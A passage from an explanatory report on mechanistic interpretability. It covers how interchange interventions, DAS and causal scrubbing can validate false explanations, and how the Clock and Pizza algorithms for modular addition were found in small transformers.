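- The network performs the task correctly.

The adding network from the previous section shows roughly why. Suppose the network adds *x* and *y* first, but a researcher claims that one of its layers stores *y* + *z*. The map has to translate the layer's activations into a coordinate for *y* + *z* and others for everything else. Because the activations identify the input exactly, the map can calculate *y* + *z* itself.

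If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9), the coordinates after the swap contain 14 from the source and everything else from the base. Ordinary inputs may never produce this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations that make the network answer 15, as the claim predicts. The network then passes the test, but only because of the map.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using a reversible neural network as the map. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. On Pythia, a family of language models, the candidate scored 100% even when the models had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network can do the task. On the task of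 comparing two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

One candidate, which stores only the identity of the first object, failed. Its score stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was not powerful enough. The name-order score was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new kinds of input therefore offers some protection. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

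The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connected this restriction to the broader question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. They noted that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences.

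Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps make sense where there is reason to expect the model to store information linearly. Without such a reason, a researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that. In their largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose during training as the model got better at the task, while a powerful nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

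### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a single direction can change a network's answer even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

In a simple example, a layer has two activations. The first is 2 when a property is present and −2 when it is absent, but it has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on every test input. The source input has the property and the base input does not, so their activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

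Swapping the first activation does nothing, because later layers ignore it. Swapping the second does nothing either, because it is the same on both inputs. But DAS can also choose the diagonal between them, the direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along a direction means changing the base until it matches the source in that direction, while leaving everything at right angles to it alone:

new activations = base + (source · **v** − base · **v**) **v**

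Source · **v** is 2/√2 and base · **v** is −2/√2, so the difference is 4/√2. Multiplying this by **v** gives (2, 2), and adding that to the base activations gives (0, 2). Because the second activation is now 2, the answer changes as it would if the network used the property. But swapping the whole layer would give (2, 0), which would not change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the middle of a language model. Earlier work on the two-name task had identified the parts of the model that matter and found that one MLP layer (a layer that processes each token separately) contributed almost nothing. DAS still found a direction in that layer that seemed to control the answer by encoding the position of the names. MLP layers are especially prone to this pattern because many directions in their internal activations have no effect on their output.

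Another explanation is that the layer may in fact represent the name positions twice, with two effects that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because their argument implies that such directions exist in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a model. They do not reject DAS in general. On the same task, DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses this direction.

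Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. A layer may store a variable along a direction that is partly invisible to later layers. The variable is still real, so a rule against relying on the invisible part would exclude good explanations. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

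Méloux and colleagues point out that a direction found by DAS still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. This partly answers the criticism, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that the swap created a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Making gender control the verb

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues extended the argument in *Parasite Features* to directions that a model uses for something else. They chose an algorithm that no competent model of English should implement, which uses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine. It would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

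They needed only a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that switches the verb between singular and plural. A suitable linear map can connect these directions, so that swapping gender changes the verb. They proved that such a map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and clustered tightly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

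In Pythia 1B, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates made the nonsense rule work. This map is only slightly more flexible than the ones DAS normally uses. A rotation alone had some effect but did not control the verb reliably, so ordinary DAS would have given a weaker false result.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis than the gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Previous researchers had looked for a "carry" variable in it without success, but one appeared with the more flexible map. Transferring "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 would, as predicted, change the answer from 91 to 81.

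Three observations count against it:

- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- A map could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.
- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers repeated the analysis on genuine agreement between subject and verb, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produced their own answers.

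The first observation is not decisive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Checking whether the model could reach the swapped state on its own would also miss some cases, because a parasitic swap may produce a state that the model normally produces for different inputs.

### When errors cancel in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. A false hypothesis can pass this test, even though the method does not search for a flexible map. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small programs whose workings were known in advance.

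The method did well on the first test. A program added four digits in a certain order, and 24 hypotheses each specified an order. The right order gave an error of 0, as did harmless changes to it, such as swapping the first two digits added. The error rose as hypotheses got more of the order wrong.

It failed on a program that was itself slightly wrong. The task was to add a list of numbers ending in either +1 or −1, but the program always gave a total that was 2 too high. A false hypothesis said that it ignored the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaced that number at random:

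- Half the time, the replacement was the same as the original and the error stayed at 2.
- A quarter of the time, −1 replaced +1. This lowered the total by 2 and happened to correct the program's mistake, so the error was 0.
- A quarter of the time, +1 replaced −1 and the error rose to 4.

The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the program's performance. Looking at the individual cases would have exposed the hypothesis as false. A more extreme example used a program that was supposed to compute XOR but returned its first input. The hypothesis that it returned its second input also passed, because either input alone does no better than chance at XOR. Cancellation can happen only when a program makes mistakes, so the risk is greatest for networks that do a task badly.

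A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. If the hypothesis is only that one part of the network sorts the list, scrubbing cannot reveal which sorting method that part uses. A commenter on the post replied that the problem is with the hypothesis, because a researcher who broke the proposed method into steps and matched each step to part of the network would see the hypothesis fail if the network used another method. The commenter also suggested thinking of scrubbing as working out one prediction of a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can pass because false hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, but a true hypothesis should not fail.

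### Reading a low score and a high one

The table applies these results to the four kinds of mistake from the start of the report.

| Mistake | When a low score reveals it | How a high score can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong candidate | A rival scores clearly higher | The swaps do not separate the rivals, or errors cancel in the average |
| Stating every candidate in the wrong variables | All the candidates score badly, although a poor search can look the same | The wrong variable changes along with the right one, or the map constructs it |
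| Leaving something out | The tests include cases that the explanation does not cover | The tests stay within the cases that it does cover |
| Assuming a single algorithm | Each candidate fits only some of the inputs | Researchers stop looking after one candidate passes |

A low score is most useful when researchers also look at the wrong answers. The position variable scored badly on long lists, but the answers clustered around the predicted position, which showed that the variable was worth keeping. The score would have been the same if the wrong answers had been scattered over the whole list.

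To guard against misleading high scores, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends choosing which part of the network to test before seeing any intervention results, and comparing the effect with a control that uses the same search procedure in the same place. A random rotation is a weaker control because it involves no search, and much of the risk comes from the search. The random-weight Pythia models show how much a powerful search can achieve when there is no learned algorithm to find.

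Papers often don't state what a score depends on. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that connect its tests to its causal claims. They write that "Validation is not identification" and recommend stating those assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining how the conclusion would change if it were false. For the XOR networks, one such assumption would be that every neuron computes a logic gate, and printing the neurons' activations on the four possible inputs would be enough to show that this is false.

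## How was the Fourier algorithm for modular addition read from the weights?

The best-known success of bottom-up weight inspection is working out how a network does modular addition. Neel Nanda, who found the algorithm, had not thought of it beforehand.

The task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Addition modulo 7 keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, so 3 + 5 gives 1. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 as the modulus, so the inputs and answers run from 0 to 112 and there are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

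They trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. To answer unseen pairs correctly, the network must have learned some method rather than just memorized its training data. Nanda told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he had no idea what was happening but thought it should be possible to reverse-engineer a network this small.

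The network is a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It receives three tokens, *a*, *b* and "=", and represents each one as an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads bring information about *a* and *b* to the position of the "=", and an MLP layer of 512 neurons processes it. The output weights then turn the neurons' activations into 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The network receives *a* and *b* as labels rather than quantities, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

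### From stripes to five frequencies

The first clue came from Tom Lieberum, one of the paper's authors, who noticed that values inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs changed. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) repeats the analysis and shows how to make this pattern visible. Running every pair of inputs through the network gives 12,769 activations for each neuron. Arranged in a grid with one row for each value of *a* and one column for each value of *b*, these activations form a repeating pattern. Balcells calls this rearrangement the most interesting conceptual leap of the exercise, and a hard one to grasp.

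The embeddings required a similar change of viewpoint. Each input is represented by 128 numbers, and the pattern appears only when one follows a single one of those 128 positions across all 113 inputs. Balcells had expected to look at all 128 numbers for a single input, such as 5.

The Fourier transform, the standard tool for analyzing repeating patterns, rewrites any list of 113 values as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves, which together make up the Fourier basis. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* full cycles as the input goes from 0 to 113. Because the transform loses no information, it can describe any network, even one that has nothing to do with waves, so the result is informative only if a few waves are enough. When Nanda and colleagues transformed the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 frequencies had significant weight. Later parts of the network made significant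 use of only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The same frequencies also appeared elsewhere in the network. One attention head followed a wave of frequency 35, and the first neuron in the MLP layer followed one of frequency 42. The logits gave the most direct evidence of the algorithm. Of the 12,769 possible combinations of waves in *a* and *b*, only 20 had significant weight in the logits. For each of the five frequencies, these were the four products of a cosine or sine wave in *a* and a cosine or sine wave in *b* of the same frequency. Such products appear in the school formulas for the cosine and sine of the sum of two angles.

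Nanda told AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account. He now thinks the algorithm is the obvious way for a neural network to do modular addition, but he said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

### Addition as rotation

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 7, each number *n* sits *n* sevenths of the way round. To add 3 and 5, the algorithm rotates by three sevenths of a circle and then by another five sevenths. The total of eight sevenths ends at the same point as one seventh, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate step to reduce 8 to 1. Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication, and later researchers named it the Clock algorithm to distinguish it from a variant called Pizza.

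For modulus *P* and frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights turn the angle back by *c*:
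   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies that the network uses.

If *c* is the right answer, turning back by *c* returns exactly to the starting point, where the cosine has its maximum of 1.

With *P* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. Step 2 combines these into 0.62 and 0.78, the cosine and sine for the number 1. Step 3 then gives *c* = 1 a score of 1. The next-highest scores are 0.62, for *c* = 0 and *c* = 2.

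The right answer already wins, but not by much. The table shows what happens when frequencies 2 and 3 are added with equal weight.

| Possible answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
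| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so the right answer has different neighbours each time. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. Adding the scores across frequencies therefore increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 3.5.

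With a modulus of 113, the numbers are much closer together on the circle, and a single frequency gives the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998. To make the right answer just ten times as probable as one of these, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 1,500. That would take large weights, and training included weight decay, which continually shrinks weights towards zero. Several frequencies together can separate the answers with much smaller weights. In the network that Nanda studied, for example, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives it −0.990.

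The network can get sines and cosines easily, because it needs them for only 113 inputs and the embedding can store those values as a lookup table. Step 3 is also easy, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that the output weights can contain.

Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which no weighted sum can do. An attention head can do it approximately, because it multiplies the information it carries by its attention weights. Two of the four heads do this, each for one frequency. The neurons can also multiply, because they apply a nonlinear function to a sum. If a neuron squared *x* + *y*, for example, the result would include 2*xy*.

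Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tried several such functions in a simpler network without attention. The network could hardly learn even the training pairs with a straight line. It did badly on unseen pairs with tanh, an S-shaped curve that has no squared term near zero. It worked well with both squaring and the usual rule of replacing negative values with zero.

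### Checking the algorithm against the network

To see whether the network worked this way, Nanda and colleagues first looked at its output weights, which map the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Almost all of this map lay in ten of the 113 possible independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size.

They then measured what the neurons supplied along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

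44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The formula in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. In all ten directions, a single wave in *a* + *b* explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula containing waves of only one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

The network produces more than 1.4 million logits across all possible inputs. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, explained 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with the output of this formula, the loss fell. Training minimises the loss, which is lower when right answers get a higher probability. If the formula had left out something the network needed, the loss should have risen. The improvement had little practical value because the network was already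 almost always right.

Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which they describe as a "correctness check". Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The table gives the results of broader changes.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
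| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would result in a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing.

Some of these ablations remove a frequency from the logits in an unusual way. The researchers ran every pair of inputs through the network and then subtracted a wave from all the results at once, rather than changing a value inside the network and letting it finish the calculation. Nanda told AXRP that this was "a kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with". The last two changes in the table avoid this problem because they alter the activations for each input separately, and they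 give the clearest evidence that the network depends on these waves.

Nanda first found a candidate algorithm through bottom-up inspection, then used ablations to test that hypothesis. The ablations could show that the five frequencies mattered, but the researchers already had to know which frequencies to remove.

Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers study grokking. They removed the key frequencies from copies of the network saved during training and measured how much worse it did on its training pairs. The damage grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which suggests that the network gradually came to rely on the algorithm while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. That accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

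### Could someone have guessed the algorithm?

A researcher who started from a hypothesis would probably have tried the way people do modular addition, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. This method has two intermediate variables, the ordinary total and whether it has reached 113. The Clock algorithm uses neither, because it represents totals as points on a circle. With a modulus of 7, for example, totals of 1 and 8 are the same point, so the algorithm never needs to check whether the total is too large. Interchange interventions could have ruled out the human method, but the researcher could not have learned from a low score alone that the network uses circles. If every candidate had used the ordinary total, they would all have had the same framing error.

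However, Nanda told AXRP that a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had come up with the algorithm independently. If someone had included it among the candidates, hypothesis-first testing could have confirmed it.

Even then, the tester would have needed to find out which frequencies the network used. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* describes two training runs with the same settings, data and random seed. One ended with four frequencies and the other with five, which 575-lab attributes to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 training steps.

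### The choice of basis as a bet

Nanda's use of the Fourier basis relied on a hypothesis about which patterns would matter, although he did not start with the Clock algorithm.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer network trained to add modulo 23, in which each of the 512 neurons settled on a single frequency. The paper shows mathematically that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner depends on which starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. Wang and colleagues object that this analysis, because it breaks the weights down into waves from the start, has to "presuppose that the Fourier basis is related to modular addition". Their objection is to this theory of training, but Nanda's inspection relied on the same choice.

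There were good reasons to choose the Fourier basis. The activations visibly repeated before anyone transformed them, and the task is periodic, as Google PAIR, a research group that publishes visual explanations of machine learning, points out. Choosing a basis also assumes less than proposing an algorithm, because it leaves open what the network does with the waves. A bad choice would probably be noticeable, because the weight would be spread over most of the 56 frequencies instead of six.

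Wang and colleagues also showed how to derive the basis from the training data. If *a* is 3 and the modulus is 7, the answers for *b* = 0 to 6 are 3, 4, 5, 6, 0, 1, 2. Changing *a* only shifts this list. Shifting a wave changes where it starts but not its frequency, so early in training each frequency can grow or shrink almost independently of the others. A researcher could therefore work out that the Fourier basis is the natural one for the task before training a network.

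The same method gives a different basis for another task. Wang and colleagues trained a network to apply XOR to the matching binary digits of two numbers from 0 to 63. Their theory predicted that the weights would follow the Hadamard basis, a set of patterns made only of +1 and −1, and many neurons did develop these patterns. Many of the patterns break up into several waves in the Fourier basis, so someone who tried a Fourier transform first because it had worked for modular addition would have got a much messier picture of this network.

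### What the wrong view hides

Modular addition can look just as confusing in the wrong basis. Researchers often look for structure in embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. When 575-lab plotted a network's embeddings along the top two directions, the plots looked alike at the start of training, after the network had memorised its training pairs, and after it had learned to answer every pair.

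The circles were there, but this view showed parts of several on top of one another. In 575-lab's network with a modulus of 113, four frequencies had similar strength and each needed two dimensions for its circle, so the best two-dimensional view captured only 30% of the variation. When 575-lab chose a separate plane for each frequency, clear circles appeared. Choosing planes this way favours the expected result, and about 50% of the signal in such a plane would match the chosen frequency anyway. In the trained network, between 97.6% and 99.6% matched.

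A researcher who saw only the PCA plots might have concluded that the embeddings had no simple structure, much as the labels "black" and "white" misled researchers about Othello-GPT.

PCA does better when researchers examine more than two directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) applied PCA to five transformers trained to add modulo 113, along with a new method that favours directions with a strong effect on later layers. Neither method uses Fourier waves to choose its directions. In four of the networks, 13 to 18 of the 30 PCA directions examined each followed a single frequency almost perfectly. In the fifth, PCA found only 5 such directions, while the new method found 13.

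These results partly answer the objection, because they show that the wave structure isn't just a product of the Fourier transform. But the researchers still identified each direction by checking how well a single Fourier wave described it. Without that step, they would have known which directions were important but not what those directions represented.

Balcells also made an easily missed assumption by arranging the grid of activations in numerical order of the inputs, although the network receives the inputs only as labels. With the inputs in random order, the grid would not have shown the repeating pattern.

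Even with the right basis, it matters where in the network one looks first. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. The embeddings of these networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies, but three of the networks still answered more than 99.95% of unseen pairs correctly, and the sum of cosines explained 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it learns. If Nanda had started with one of these networks, he would not have found the clue of six frequencies in the embedding matrix.

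## What did the first reading of modular addition miss?

Circles in the embeddings are not enough to determine which algorithm a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which learns how much information to take from each input. The other had attention fixed to always take the same amount from both. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers around circles. Each scored about 99.8% on a measure where 100% means that the main directions in the embeddings follow single waves perfectly.

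Ordinary attention can do some of the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs, but fixed attention can only add the two embeddings and pass the sum to the neurons. Zhong and colleagues found that the fixed-attention network used a different method, which they named Pizza.

### Finding the angle of a midpoint

Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies one fourteenth of the way round. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies four sevenths of the way round, in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 1 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

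With *w* = 2π*k*/*P* as before, the network does the following:

1. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) ).
2. The neurons double the midpoint's angle. This turns *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 into *w*(*a* + *b*) and brings the two ends of each line together.
3. The output weights compare the result with each possible answer *c*, which gives the score |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

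A network can approximately double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The approximation is crude. When *t* is 20 degrees, it gives 0.60 instead of 0.77. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated version with more terms.

The score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 at frequency 1, that factor is cos(2π/7), or about 0.62. The factor is the same for every answer, so the right answer still scores highest, but its lead falls from 0.38 to 0.23. For 0 and 3, which are nearly opposite each other, the factor is 0.22 and the lead is only 0.08.

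With an even modulus such as 12, some pairs of numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Later layers of the network therefore cannot distinguish these pairs at that frequency. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but small errors elsewhere can easily outweigh a lead of 0.08.

Other frequencies help because they put different pairs opposite each other. For 3 and 5, the factor is 0.22 at frequency 2 but 0.90 at frequency 3. When the scores at all three frequencies are added, the right answer leads by 1.52, compared with 3.50 under Clock.

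### How the difference came to light

Zhong and colleagues tested a prediction of Clock. If a network multiplies waves in *a* by waves in *b*, a small change to the embedding of *a* generally affects a logit differently from the same change to the embedding of *b*. If the network uses only the midpoint, the two effects are the same. Gradient symmetry, their measure of how closely the effects match, was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. The first figure is evidence against Clock, but it follows almost directly from the network's design, because fixed attention adds the embeddings before the neurons act on them.

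The logits were more informative. Under Clock, the right answer's logit is the same for all inputs. Zhong and colleagues arranged the right answers' logits in a grid with one row for each value of *a* − *b*. In the fixed-attention network, the logits were nearly equal within each row but differed between rows. They then divided the average spread within a row by the spread of the whole grid. This ratio is near 0 when *a* − *b* determines the logit. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

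Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The fixed-attention network then got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. In the ordinary network, accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. When three circles were left, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% right and the ordinary one got everything right. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

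The discovery combined both practices. Clock was the written hypothesis, and its failed predictions showed that the network was using a different algorithm. The pattern in the grid suggested what that algorithm might be, and the researchers then tested it. More inspection of the embeddings would not have helped, since they looked the same in both networks. A change to the network that removed a part Clock could use prompted the discovery.

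When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, one-layer networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the attention had to be closer to ordinary before they switched. Some networks in between may use Clock for some circles and Pizza for others.

But neither account covers every network. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task met the researchers' standard for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The standard relies on PCA, which mixes circles of similar strength, as 575-lab's plots showed, so it may have missed circles in some of these networks.

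### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had run every input and established from the outputs that the neurons double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, asked how the neurons do it. They studied the fixed-attention design, again with a modulus of 59.

Almost every neuron worked at one main frequency and responded most strongly to midpoints in one particular direction, φ. Its output weights favoured answers at the angle 2φ. Write *s* for the midpoint's angle, *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron with direction φ contributes

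max(0, cos(*s* − φ)) × cos(*wc* − 2φ)

to the score of answer *c*. If a network had a neuron for every possible direction, the total would be an integral, the area under a curve, and it has an exact value:

∫ max(0, cos(*s* − φ)) cos(*wc* − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is the Clock score, up to a constant. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one for each neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons at one frequency pointed in directions about three degrees apart on average. The approximation was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

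Yip and colleagues also used the integral to guarantee a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input. The limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, and they attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the network places its rectangles. The pattern also didn't hold in every network. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, counting each network's frequencies separately.

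They then found something odd. The Clock formula fitted the complete logits of this supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. The neurons turned out to carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For nearly opposite inputs, where Pizza is weakest, cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's score. For inputs close together, where Pizza is strongest, it lowers the score. The logits then depend much less on *a* − *b* and look more like Clock's.

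Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles that produce this correction and named them "accompanying pizzas". They concluded that these circles mattered little, because the network got 99.7% of pairs right with only the main circles but 16.7% with only the accompanying ones. However, when they compared the Clock and Pizza formulas, they kept one circle at a time, which removed the correction. This probably explains why their comparison favoured Pizza and the comparison on complete logits favoured Clock.

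It also weakens one piece of evidence from the original analysis, the close fit between a sum of cosines and the logits of Nanda's network. A network that averages its embeddings can pass the same test, so a good fit is weak evidence of how a network computes its logits.

### Noisy neurons and square waves

Two accounts from 2026 focus on what individual neurons do. In He and colleagues' modulo-23 network, each neuron's signal is noisy, and no single neuron identifies the right answer. Together, the neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies, and within each frequency their directions are spread evenly around the circle. Much of the noise therefore cancels when the output weights add up the signals, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. The neurons also follow Yip and colleagues' rule that the output angle is twice the input angle.

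Majority voting and numerical integration describe the same sum, but the first explains why the noise disappears and the second gives the value that remains. Wang and colleagues proved that the directions don't need to be evenly spaced if there are enough neurons. When each neuron has a single frequency and random phases (a wave's phase is where its cycle starts), the probability of a right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

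The waves may not be smooth. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks without attention or embeddings on addition modulo 97. Their input weights jumped between a high and a low value, close to a square wave rather than the cosines described in earlier work. The strongest cosine in a square wave accounts for about 81% of its variation, so a Fourier analysis that keeps only the strongest frequency would find the right frequency but miss the shape.

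Whether the input weights were square waves or cosines made little difference in a well-trained network. When Swaroop replaced the input weights with ideal square waves of the same frequency and phase, and the output weights with cosines, accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.92%. With cosines throughout, it was 99.96%. The replacement mattered much more in networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong. Using square waves in place of their learned input weights raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 0.40% to 95.8%, so the weights of these networks already contained most of the algorithm.

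### Remainders that are almost right

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, started from a different hypothesis. They expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem whenever the modulus could be factored. According to the theorem, when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders on division by those factors identify any number below the modulus. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

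Early results fit the hypothesis, because the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency and several that did not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike, so the researchers loosened the hypothesis. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, moving 6 numbers along takes the same wave through 66/67 of a cycle. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

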